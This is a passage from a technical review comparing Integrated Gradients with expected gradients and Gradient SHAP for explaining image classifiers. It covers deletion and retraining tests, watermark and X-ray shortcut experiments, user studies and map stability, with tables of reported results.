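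The handwritten digits in the same paper show how the background set affects which pixels get credit. With a black baseline, pixels outside a digit's strokes cannot get any credit. When Zhuo and Ge explained a 1 with pictures of 7s as the background set, some credit went to places where the 7s had ink and the 1 did not. When they moved the 1 sideways, those places stayed the same because the 7s had not moved.

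### Insertion and deletion tests

Most comparisons avoid human outlines and test the ranking of pixels on the network itself. Martino and Tschiatschek do so as follows:

1. Reduce the map to one number per pixel, the largest absolute score among its three colour values.
2. Rank the pixels by this number.
3. Make a blurred copy of the photograph. At 224 by 224 pixels, each blurred pixel is the average of a window 23 pixels wide.
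4. For deletion, replace the photograph's pixels with blurred ones, from the highest rank down, and record the probability of the original top class along the way.
5. For insertion, start from the blurred copy and restore the original pixels in the same order.
6. Rescale the probabilities so that the blurred copy counts as 0 and the photograph as 1, and measure the area under each curve.

If the rescaled probability falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 as deletion replaces each successive quarter of the pixels, the area under the curve is 0.375. As in the tests by Walker and colleagues, a small area is good for deletion and a large area is good for insertion.

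Martino and Tschiatschek used 1,001 ImageNet photographs. They computed expected gradients by averaging IG over eight baselines from a fixed pool of images, with 16 steps for each baseline. For IG itself, they specify a straight path but not the baseline image. The table compares their results with those of Zhuo and Ge, who ran similar tests.

| Study and network | Insertion, IG | Insertion, expected gradients | Deletion, IG | Deletion, expected gradients |
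|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and Ge, Inception-v3 | 0.476 | 0.557 | 0.205 | 0.116 |
| Martino and Tschiatschek, Inception-v3 | 0.647 | 0.634 | 0.271 | 0.267 |
| Same study, ResNet-18 | 0.415 | 0.398 | 0.178 | 0.165 |
| Same study, ResNet-50 | 0.481 | 0.482 | 0.226 | 0.205 |
| Same study, ResNet-101 | 0.570 | 0.572 | 0.278 | 0.261 |
| Same study, ResNet-152 | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.324 | 0.296 |

Expected gradients clearly outperforms integrated gradients in the 2024 study, *IG²*, but in the newer study the two methods' 95% intervals overlap in every row. The studies differ most on Inception-v3, which both tested. Different baselines or replacement pixels could explain the difference, and sampling error from using only eight baselines may have reduced the advantage of expected gradients. The *IG²* result therefore does not show that expected gradients is generally better on ImageNet.

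Two rankings can share few of their top pixels and still lower the probability equally fast, so similar scores do not imply similar maps. These studies score each method's maps separately and do not report the overlap between them. Martino and Tschiatschek did find a consistent difference in how concentrated the scores are. They used the Gini index, which is 0 if all entries have the same size and close to 1 if a few entries hold nearly all of the total. On the five networks in the table, IG scored between 0.61 and 0.62 and expected gradients between 0.53 and 0.56, with margins of about 0.003. Expected gradients therefore spreads its scores more evenly over the image, as one would expect from averaging over baselines.

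Neither method was better on all of their other measures. IG led on all five networks, by 0.009 to 0.025, on a variant of insertion that also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the rise in probability. Expected gradients did better on infidelity, where lower is better, with 0.165 against IG's 0.232 on ResNet-50. The infidelity test adds slight noise to the photograph, multiplies the noise by the map's scores to predict the change in output, and measures the squared error of the prediction. For a linear model, the map with no error is the list of weights. IG and expected gradients multiply those weights by distances from a baseline, so neither could score perfectly even if its map were exactly right by its own definition.

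### Why these tests are suspect

Halfway through a deletion test, the picture is a patchwork of sharp and blurred pixels unlike anything in the training data. The probability of "dog" may fall because the dog's face has gone, or because the network has never seen such an image. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) gives figures that help to separate the two causes. The study divided each ImageNet picture into 16 square patches and deleted the one whose loss did the most damage. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76% to 42%. After further training on pictures with missing patches, the same network's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. The further training thus removed about a third of the original 34-point drop. This third is only a rough estimate of the effect of unfamiliarity, because the network may also have learned to get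 by with less of the object.

The confound can affect the two methods differently. Deleting a map's top pixels creates speckle if they are scattered over the picture, but one smooth blot if they form a compact group. The blot may change a network's prediction less than the speckle does, even if both deletions remove equally useful pixels.

The choice of replacement pixels can also favour one method. Among the established methods that Martino and Tschiatschek tested, Blur IG got the best insertion and deletion scores, including an insertion score of 0.758 on Inception-v3. Blur IG follows a path of increasingly blurred copies of the image instead of a straight line, and they suspect it scored well partly because their test also replaces pixels with blurred ones.

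### Retraining on the altered images

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed one remedy, called remove and retrain (ROAR). It removes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered training images before measuring its accuracy on the altered test images. If the highest-scored pixels are the ones that matter, the new network should do badly.

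Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, show that the outcome can be absurd. They removed 90% of the pixels from handwritten digits, at random or starting with those IG scored highest. The retrained network classified 78.6% of the digits correctly after random removal and 97.0% after IG-guided removal. By ROAR's logic, IG would be far worse than chance at finding the important pixels.

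They trace the problem to negative scores. Suppose stripes count as evidence for "zebra" but get negative scores for "tiger". Removing the highest-scored pixels then removes the stripes from zebras but not from tigers. A new network can now recognise tigers by their stripes alone, so the removal has added a clue that the original pictures did not contain.

A pixel can get a negative score even if it raises the raw score of its class. If two classes start with equal raw scores, and a pixel raises "tiger" by 0.5 and "zebra" by 1, the probability of "tiger" falls from 0.5 to 0.38. A map for the probability of "tiger" gives that pixel a negative score, although a map for the raw score gives it a positive one.

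Cai and colleagues reverse the test by keeping the highest-scored pixels and deleting the rest, so higher accuracy is better. They also found a substitute for full retraining that needs less computation: adjusting only the network's last layer, with 10% of the training images. In a companion test, they remove the pixels with the largest scores regardless of sign, so lower accuracy is better. They applied both tests to ImageNet with ResNet-50 and with Swin-T, a transformer, which lets distant parts of an image interact more directly than ResNet-50 does. The paper defines IG's baseline and the background set of expected gradients only in general terms. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

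| Network and test | Random order | IG | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, keep the top 60% | 43.3 | 51.9 | 51.1 |
| ResNet-50, keep the top 10% | 13.0 | 24.7 | 22.1 |
| ResNet-50, remove the largest 40% | 43.3 | 25.7 | 25.2 |
| Swin-T, keep the top 60% | 51.6 | 57.4 | 67.8 |
| Swin-T, keep the top 10% | 8.0 | 9.9 | 19.4 |
| Swin-T, remove the largest 40% | 51.6 | 54.9 | 50.4 |

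On ResNet-50, IG is slightly ahead when the test keeps pixels, and the two methods are about level when it removes them. On Swin-T, expected gradients is far ahead when the test keeps pixels, and IG does little better than a random order. When the test removes pixels, IG does slightly worse than a random order. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the network, even with the same pictures and the same test.

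Cai and colleagues suggest two reasons why IG fails on Swin-T. The output may be flat over a long stretch of the path, or the effects of interacting pixels may cancel. Their example of cancellation is $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. The two inputs stay equal along the whole path, so the gradient is 0 and both inputs score 0, although changing either one alone would change the output. From a second baseline at $(1, 0)$, IG gives $(0, -1)$, so expected gradients, which averages over the two baselines, gives $(0, -0.5)$. Varied baselines may thus have kept expected gradients from failing on Swin-T. IG also recovered when Cai and colleagues added noise to the images along its path, which supports the idea that the straight path caused the failure, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

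Adjusting only the last layer also leaves much of the shift in place. On STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Cai and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels at random and compared three ways of adapting the network. Full retraining reached 60.2% accuracy, adjusting all layers with a fifth of the training images reached 33.9%, and adjusting the last layer with a tenth of them reached 15.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The loss of information was the same in all three, so most of the drop in accuracy in the last-layer test comes from poor adaptation. The ImageNet results in the table come from the same kind of test.

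Full retraining adapts better, but the new network may rely on pixels that the original ignored. Its accuracy is then better evidence about the information in the pictures than about the network the map was meant to explain.

### Training with deleted patches

Hesse and colleagues avoid having to retrain for every attribution method. They continue training the network once, with one random patch missing from half of the training pictures, and then test every method on that same network:

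1. Divide each test picture into 16 patches.
2. Delete one patch at a time by setting it to zero, and record how far the raw score of the labelled class falls.
3. Add up the map's scores inside each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and average it over all test pictures.

The network was trained on pictures with one missing patch, so such pictures no longer differ from its training data in that way. The patch is chosen at random, independently of the picture, so the gaps cannot reveal the class, as they can in ROAR. The extra training changed the network little. For ResNet-50, the probability of the labelled class changed by 0.049 on average, while ResNet-50 and VGG-16, another standard network, differ by 0.133 on average.

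The table shows the rank correlations for ResNet-50 before and after the extra training. Grad-CAM produces coarse maps from the network's last convolutional layer.

| Method | Original network | Network trained with deleted patches |
|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| IG, uniform baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on the original network, but its score fell by nearly a third after the extra training, while the score for IG barely changed. So unfamiliar images can change how the methods rank in a deletion test.

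This remedy does not directly rank the two methods, because Hesse and colleagues tested neither expected gradients nor Gradient SHAP. Changing IG's baseline from zero to the uniform one of Sturmfels and colleagues does raise the score by about 0.06. That is surprising, since the test deletes patches by setting them to zero, which ought to favour the zero baseline. On FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird pictures, the zero baseline scored higher, at 0.587 compared with 0.562 for the uniform one.

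Replacing signed scores with their absolute values also lowered the result for the uniform baseline, from 0.255 to 0.125. The insertion and deletion tests of Martino and Tschiatschek take absolute values in their first step, so they may miss real differences between the pixels that IG and expected gradients mark as evidence against a class.

The patch test cannot evaluate the map within a patch, which covers 56 by 56 pixels in a picture of the usual size. It also deletes only one patch at a time. If the network can recognise a dog from either ear alone, deleting one ear changes little, and the test penalises a map that gives both ears high scores.

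### Variation between training runs

Retraining the network can change a map even when the method, baseline and photograph stay the same. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) found that gradients fluctuate considerably between image classifiers that differ only in the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and several other methods were affected to different degrees, but with all of them, maps from two training runs could highlight different features of the same picture. Averaging over networks with different initial weights removed these artefacts.

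Average test scores can hide this variation. Hesse and colleagues repeated their extra training with five seeds, and the resulting rankings of the attribution methods correlated at 0.996 or higher. But a method can keep its average score while its map for a particular photograph changes. All five networks also started from the same trained weights, so they probably resembled one another more than networks trained from scratch would.

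Any comparison between separately trained networks should be judged against how much maps differ when only the training seed changes. Suppose one network was trained on watermarked pictures and another on clean ones, and their maps for the same photograph have a rank correlation of 0.6. If two networks trained on the same clean pictures with different seeds also reach only 0.6, the comparison is no evidence that the watermarks changed the map.

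A comparison of a clean and a foggy photograph on one fixed network uses the same weights for both, so seed variation cannot create a difference between the two maps. It can still make the result specific to that network, so a claim about how Integrated Gradients or Gradient SHAP responds to fog in general needs several training runs.

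## Test images with features the model never saw in training

A watermark on a test photograph may get a high attribution score because the network responds to it, or only because it is bright and has sharp edges. Clark and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by running Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP on the watermarked cat and dog images described earlier. They conclude that the attribution maps mostly follow whatever stands out in the picture and depend little on what the network learned. If that is right, neither method is much use for checking what a network relies on.

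### One watermark, three training sets

The images were 128 by 128 pixels, with brightness values from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). The watermark, a logo with some text, covered 12% of the pixels and brightened them. Black pixels rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, and mid-grey pixels to between 0.8 and 0.9.

Clark and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the same pictures. In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, and in the clean version none did. They trained 25 networks per version, one for each combination of five random splits of the pictures and five sets of initial weights. The table shows the networks' average AUROC on each kind of test set.

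| Training pictures | Class-linked test | Balanced test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Clean | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The class-linked networks clearly relied on the watermark, while the balanced networks had learned to cope with it and did about equally well everywhere.

To measure how much credit a map gives the watermark, Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score and averaged over the three colours. They then divided the average over the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. A result of 1 means that these pixels score no higher than the rest, and a map with all its credit on the watermark would reach 8.3. They computed this relative importance for every test picture with and without the watermark, always over the same pixels. These are the means for cats:

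| Training pictures | IG, no watermark | IG, watermark | Gradient SHAP, no watermark | Gradient SHAP, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 1.11 | 1.89 | 1.10 | 1.87 |
| Balanced | 1.03 | 1.72 | 1.03 | 1.70 |
| Clean | 1.17 | 2.44 | 1.16 | 2.38 |

The watermark's pixels scored well above average in every row, and highest in the networks that had never seen a watermark. Scores for dogs were slightly lower but in the same order, and a version in which the watermark's position varied gave similar results. Two "maps" that involve no network showed much the same pattern. A simple edge-detection filter scored 1.07 without the watermark and 1.79 with it, and the raw pixel values scored 0.97 and 1.40.

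Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark explained 64% of the variance in relative importance for IG and 63% for Gradient SHAP. The choice of training pictures explained 11% and 10%, but only 2% for both methods when the comparison was limited to class-linked and balanced training. A user who wants to know whether a watermark has become a shortcut needs to tell those two kinds of training apart, so the result looks like strong evidence against using either method for that purpose.

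### Why the two methods agree

The methods agree partly because of how they were set up. Clark and colleagues used the Captum library with its default settings and an all-zero baseline for Gradient SHAP. They do not state a baseline for IG, but Captum's default is also zero. Both methods therefore almost certainly compared every picture with a black image, and Gradient SHAP was estimating the same map as IG from five random draws.

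The small remaining gaps fit this explanation. With a black baseline, each score is the pixel's value times an average gradient. Gradient SHAP estimates that average from five draws, which leaves random errors, and taking absolute values stops those errors from cancelling between pixels. The errors make the gradient part of the map more even, which moves relative importance towards that of the raw pixel values. For watermarked cats, the raw pixel values have a relative importance of 1.40, and all three Gradient SHAP means lie between that value and the corresponding IG mean.

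The experiment therefore did not test Gradient SHAP with photographs as the background set, and the choice of background set could matter. Suppose a network adds 2 to its "dog" score whenever the watermark is present. With a black baseline, the watermark gets an attribution of 2 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. Half of the pictures in the class-linked training set carry the watermark. With that training set as the background set, the watermark gets an attribution of +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, because its absence is evidence for "cat".

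Clark and colleagues reasoned that if the maps reflected learned information, the watermark's position should have similar importance in both cases for the class-linked networks. They treat the gap between 1.11 and 1.89 as evidence against this. But a missing watermark can hardly receive importance when the baseline is black, whatever the network has learned, because the baseline has no watermark either.

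### Brightness and the black baseline

Much of what Clark and colleagues call salience comes from the black baseline. Pixels close to the baseline's value get low scores, and bright pixels are far from it. The watermark raised the relative brightness of its area from 0.97 to 1.40. If the average gradients had stayed the same, the IG scores there would have risen by a factor of roughly 1.44.

They rose by a factor of 1.70 in the class-linked networks, 1.67 in the balanced ones and 2.09 in those trained on clean pictures. Dividing out the brightness leaves factors of about 1.18, 1.16 and 1.44. This correction is rough because bright pixels may also have unusual gradients, but it suggests that brightness accounts for most of the rise in the networks trained with the watermark. The networks trained on clean pictures also responded more strongly to those pixels.

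Clark and colleagues tested the role of brightness by reversing the pixel values, so that 1 was the darkest and 0 the brightest, and training new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. The edge filter gave the same result as before. In all three kinds of network, however, Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area lower relative importance when the watermark was present. IG did the same in the class-linked and balanced networks but showed no visible shift in those trained on clean pictures. Clark and colleagues infer from this that raw pixel values influence the maps more than edges do.

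For these two methods, the reversal amounts to changing the baseline from black to white, because zero now means white. The watermark's pixels are close to white. If the baseline had stayed black, which is 1 in the new coding, an equivalent network would have given the same maps, since IG does not depend on the units. The test therefore shows how much a carelessly chosen zero baseline can affect the maps, as Kindermans and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits did, but it does not show that attribution must follow brightness.

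IG and Gradient SHAP have identical exact maps when they use the same single baseline, so the visible difference between them in the clean-trained networks does not show that the methods themselves differ. The stronger gradients on an unfamiliar watermark may have offset its short distance from white in the IG maps, while the errors from using only five draws pulled the Gradient SHAP maps towards the raw pixel values, which now gave the watermark less weight. The difference may also be small, since Clark and colleagues describe the shifts from histograms and give no means. Running Gradient SHAP with several hundred draws would show whether the difference remains.

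### A whole picture made lighter or darker

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of entire photographs, using 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. They stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the class-linked version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter.

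The networks trained on the class-linked version relied heavily on lightness. Their AUROC was 0.968 on similar test pictures but 0.643 on balanced ones. Yet both methods gave the lightness values a larger share of importance in lightened test pictures and a smaller share in darkened ones, and the networks' training made no notable difference.

The baseline again predicts the pattern, although this result looks like stronger evidence for Clark and colleagues than the watermark did, because the networks relied much more on lightness. Lightness averaged 1/3 in the darkened pictures, 1/2 in the unaltered ones and 2/3 in the lightened ones, so the average distance from a black baseline was twice as large for the lightened pictures as for the darkened ones. With a baseline at 1/2, the two averages would be equally far away. Darkness was evidence for "animal", and a black baseline is badly suited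 to crediting darkness, as the blackbird showed.

The measure also cannot distinguish a network that uses shapes from one that uses average brightness, because it counts all the credit given to lightness values. These values carry most of a photograph's outlines and textures, so a network needs them to recognise a horse even if it does not use the picture's overall brightness. Faithful maps of the two networks could therefore give the same result.

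### What the networks had learned

The 2% figure for class-linked versus balanced training understates how much training affects the watermark's score. The calculation includes pictures without a watermark, where the networks differ less, and its total variance includes the large difference between pictures with and without one. Based on the means and standard errors that Clark and colleagues report, training explains about 11% of the variance in IG scores among watermarked cats alone.

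That is still too little for a practical diagnosis. If the scores follow a bell curve, a guess from one watermarked cat image about whether the network had learned the class link would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This estimate uses scores averaged over five networks, so a guess about a single network would probably be less accurate.

Averages over many images are more informative. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes a similar method, which divides each image into blocks, summarises the attribution scores in each block and uses a statistical test to compare the block rankings for three models over a whole data set. Someone who has been given only one finished classifier may not have the other models needed for this comparison.

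It is also unclear how much credit the watermark should get in a balanced network. The watermark carries no information about the animal, but it hides part of the fur, and a network may use the watermark's brightness to infer the fur underneath. Suppose pixel $p$ shows fur plus watermark, and pixel $q$ shows only watermark. The network can recover the fur by computing $p - q$. If the fur and the watermark each contribute 1, then $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, and IG with a black baseline gives the scores $(2, -1)$. Pixel $q$ carries no information about the class, but a score of 0 would be wrong because the network needs $q$ to recover the fur.

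Clark and colleagues considered this use of uninformative pixels, known as suppression. If it were the main cause of the high scores, the watermark should have scored higher in the balanced networks than in networks that had never seen one, but it scored lower (1.72 against 2.44). Suppression therefore does not explain the overall pattern, though it may explain part of the watermark's score in the balanced networks.

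The animals add another uncertainty, because the watermark covered parts of them and the networks could use those parts. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) recommends a stricter design, in which researchers modify natural pictures so that only chosen features predict the label. A highly accurate network then has to use those features, so any credit given to other features is misleading. Clark and colleagues chose not to control the features fully, partly because earlier studies had already done so and found that many methods credit uninformative features.

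### Whether an unseen watermark deserves its score

Attribution to the watermark was highest for the networks trained on clean pictures. By Clark and colleagues' standard, this is an error, because the watermark carried no information about the class that these networks could have learned. But IG and Gradient SHAP divide a change in the output among the pixels, and a pixel can change the output without being informative about the class.

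The unseen watermark did change the networks' predictions. Their AUROC fell on the balanced test set and fell further when most of the watermarks were on dogs. Because both test sets contain the same number of watermarks, the further drop suggests that the watermark shifted the average network's predictions toward cats, although the results varied considerably between runs. Some of the credit in the maps therefore reflects what the networks did, and these maps could help a user find out why predictions had become worse.

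It is still unclear how much of the credit is faithful, because the measure ignores signs. Two watermark pixels with scores of +2 and −2 count as 4, even though together they add nothing to the output. Clark and colleagues had each picture with and without the watermark, so they could have compared the sum of the watermark's signed scores with the actual change in output. They could also have checked whether the signed scores pushed the class-linked networks towards "dog". If a map showed this push in those networks but not in the balanced ones, it would reflect a learned link, even if the watermark's relative importance were the same in both.

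The practical advice still holds. A watermark that lights up in an IG map with a black baseline is weak evidence of a shortcut, because it also lights up in a balanced network's map. The broader claim that maps depend little on the model does not follow from the experiment, because the choice of baseline may have produced much of the effect.

### Maps from networks trained on other pictures

The clothing experiment by Adebayo and colleagues is an extreme case, because some of the networks had never seen anything like the test pictures. They used 190 pictures of clothing to test the digit network described earlier, a network trained on birds and dogs, and one trained on ImageNet. IG used the lowest possible value of every pixel as its baseline, usually black, and expected gradients used 200 training images.

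| Network compared with the clothing network | SSIM, IG | SSIM, expected gradients | Rank correlation, IG | Rank correlation, expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.69 | 0.71 | −0.003 | 0.002 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.002 | −0.003 |

The visual similarity supports Clark and colleagues, but the rank correlations seem to contradict them, because two networks would rank an image's pixels similarly if the image alone determined the scores.

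Differences in sign probably explain why the two results differ. A bright sleeve may get large positive scores from one network and large negative scores from another, so the sizes of the scores agree but their order does not. Results from two versions of SmoothGrad support this explanation. Between the clothing and digit networks, the ordinary version had a rank correlation of 0.001, while the squared version, which has no signs, had a rank correlation of 0.37. This correlation was also high for the bird and dog network, at 0.43, but it was about 0 for the ImageNet network, so signs are only part of the explanation.

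The figures for expected gradients call for some caution because they almost equal those for the gradient multiplied by the input, a simpler method that uses no baseline. The two methods' SSIM values are the same to two decimal places for all three networks, and their tiny rank correlations nearly match. The paper's appendix says that IG and expected gradients both approximate the gradient multiplied by the input, but gives no derivation.

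For a linear network, the approximation is exact if the background images average zero at every pixel. Agreement this close would be surprising in a deep network with 200 clothing images as baselines, and IG does not show it, even though the appendix puts IG in the same group. A detail of the software may be responsible. The two methods differ in another test in the same paper, so they cannot have been the same calculation in every test. Until someone repeats the clothing test, its figures for expected gradients are weak evidence about Gradient SHAP.

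### Known shortcuts in photographs

The other test used the images of birds on sky and dogs in bamboo described earlier, whose backgrounds the network could classify even without the animals. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that gave all the credit to the background. The SSIM was 0.70 for IG, 0.63 for expected gradients and 0.69 for input times gradient. All three reached 0.85 against a second ideal map, which was weighted by the scores that each method gave to the background without an animal.

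They take this as evidence that the maps reveal the shortcut. However, the comparison lacks a control network that had learned to recognise the animals. Such a network might also have given the sky and the bamboo high scores, and the maps would then have wrongly indicated a shortcut.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added such a control. In one test, they put a small hospital tag on the training X-rays of children's hands from one age group, and did the equivalent with X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They called a network reliant if adding the tag made it assign more than 85% of pictures from other classes to the tag's class, and normal if it did so for fewer than 10%. Both kinds of network then classified tagged pictures, and the table gives the SSIM between their IG maps and an ideal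 map with all the credit on the tag.

| Pictures | Reliant network | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

IG distinguished the networks fairly well on hands, slightly on knees and hardly at all on dogs. The ideal map is blank except for a small tag, and areas that are blank in both maps raise SSIM, so the high values for dogs may come partly from the area outside the tag. A tag can also change a normal network's output without changing the predicted class, so some attribution to the tag may again be faithful.

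The maps were even less helpful when the test pictures had no tag. IG maps from the reliant and normal networks then had a low SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39, but nothing in them pointed to a tag. A user who does not suspect the tag would have to find a picture that contains it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism about unknown shortcuts and argues, using a different measure, that some explanations may reveal them.

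### Known shortcuts in chest X-rays

A learned shortcut can also change the maps greatly. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, added symbols to chest X-rays, one for each of five findings such as fluid around the lungs. During training, each symbol appeared on 81% of the X-rays with its finding and 9% of those without it, a ratio of nine to one, compared with four to one for the watermark on dogs. They tested the networks on 234 X-rays from another collection, with each symbol absent, added to the X-rays with its finding, or added to those without it.

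They trained a standard classifier and a network that learned to match X-rays with the radiologists' written reports. The table gives the average AUROC before any further training, which is also when they computed the maps.

| Network and training images | No symbols | Symbols on X-rays with the finding | Symbols on X-rays without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, clean | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
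| Classifier, with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Report-matching, clean | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| Report-matching, with symbols | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |

The predictions of the classifier trained with symbols followed the symbols almost completely. Palepu and Beam combined SmoothGrad with IG from a black baseline. When symbols were present, this classifier's maps appeared to highlight only the symbols, which agrees with how it behaved.

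The classifier trained on clean X-rays is a better test of salience than the clean-trained networks of Clark and colleagues, because the unseen symbols barely affected its accuracy. If its maps highlighted the symbols anyway, they would be hard to defend as faithful. Palepu and Beam compared whole maps by cosine similarity and did not measure the credit given to the symbols, so their study does not show whether this happened.

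They also report that the report-matching network trained with symbols gave very similar maps with and without the symbols, and they take this as a sign of robustness. But the network was not robust. Its AUROC fell from 0.946 to 0.165 when the symbols moved to the wrong X-rays, so it relied heavily on them as a shortcut, which the stable maps did not reveal. The network's outputs were similarity scores between an X-ray and a set of reports. If these scores were close together, a small change could reverse the ranking of patients while leaving most of the map unchanged.

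*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a comparable case for expected gradients, in which nobody had planted the shortcuts. The networks detected COVID-19 well in X-rays from familiar sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from new hospitals. With COVID-negative training images as the background set, the maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the sources of positive and negative images. Maps for several X-rays looked similar when the background images came from the other data set.

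Such letters are bright and have sharp edges, and Clark and colleagues warn that a salient feature can make a map look right by accident. The maps alone therefore could not show that the network used the letters, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap lowered the network's odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and raised them by a factor of about a million for the negative one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive X-ray as much as the letters did, and only four raised them more for the negative one. The swap showed directly that the network relied on the letters the maps had highlighted.

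### Whether people can use the maps

Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. One classifier was normal. Another was trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as snow or a canyon, and the testers saw its results on similar pictures. The table shows the mean ratings.

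| Maps shown | Normal classifier | Background-reliant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The testers preferred the normal classifier by a wide margin when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but rated the defective classifier slightly higher when they saw IG maps. The IG maps did not help these testers notice the backgrounds. The study did not include expected gradients and tested only a few photographs per classifier, so it may not settle which kind of map people read best.

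The testers also saw the normal classifier's results for breeds absent from its training data. They rejected the classifier, mainly because it predicted the wrong breeds, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map. Adebayo and colleagues note that this may depend on the task, since most people can tell when a dog's predicted breed is wrong. Someone without the expertise to check the prediction would have to rely more on the map.

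## Corrupted, transformed and out-of-domain images

If a network still classifies a photograph of a dog as "dog" after the image is made grainy or slightly tilted, a user might expect the attribution map to stay similar. The Feature Attribution Stability Suite of Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tests this for both methods. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the maps before and after the change averaged only about 0.2 for Integrated Gradients and 0.14 for Gradient SHAP. The suite used a single all-zero baseline for Gradient SHAP, so it cannot show whether varied baselines make maps more stable.

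### Five alterations and a filter

The suite covers 70,000 pictures from ImageNet, COCO and CIFAR-10. It uses four networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which are convolutional, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Alter a picture in one of five ways: rotate it, shift it, multiply its brightness by 1.5, add random noise, or compress it as a JPEG at quality 40.
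2. Discard the pair if the network's top class has changed.
3. Compute a map for the original and a map for the altered picture.
4. Compare the maps by SSIM, rank correlation (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and the overlap of their top 100 entries.
5. Average the three results into one stability score.

Each alteration has a single fixed strength. The filter depends only on the network and the alteration, so both attribution methods are tested on the same pairs. The table gives the averages over networks and alterations, with the rank correlations also converted back to their ordinary scale.

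| Data set | Method | SSIM | Rescaled rank correlation | Ordinary rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | IG | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.206 | 0.060 |
| ImageNet | Gradient SHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.140 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | IG | 0.799 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.121 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient SHAP | 0.762 | 0.643 | 0.286 | 0.078 |
| COCO | IG | 0.703 | 0.579 | 0.158 | 0.051 |
| COCO | Gradient SHAP | 0.690 | 0.555 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

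Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar call the gap between the two methods negligible, but it looks larger on the ordinary scale, where Gradient SHAP's correlation on ImageNet is a third lower than IG's. Under IG, the two maps share about 11 of their top 100 entries, compared with about 7 under Gradient SHAP.

Both methods also score close to what unrelated maps would get. In the clothing experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, IG maps from two different networks had an SSIM of 0.69 and a rank correlation of about 0. If their top entries did not overlap, such a pair would get a stability score of (0.69 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.40. The ImageNet averages are 0.457 for IG and 0.429 for Gradient SHAP. The comparison is rough because the clothing pictures have large black areas, but it suggests that a score of 0.4 on this scale indicates very little stability.

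Grad-CAM did much better, with a stability score of 0.722 on ImageNet and an ordinary rank correlation of 0.93. Its maps start as a 7 by 7 grid, and enlarging it to the photograph's size adds no detail. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse grid absorbs small local changes. Averaging the IG scores over the same 49 blocks before comparing them would show how much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from resolution alone. LIME, which hides segments of a picture and fits a simple model to the network's responses, scored lowest on every data set.

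### Sampling error in the gap between the methods

The suite cites Captum, whose default baseline for IG is also zero. If IG used that default and Gradient SHAP added no noise, the gap measures only sampling error, as in the watermark study. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar do not state the noise level or the number of draws.

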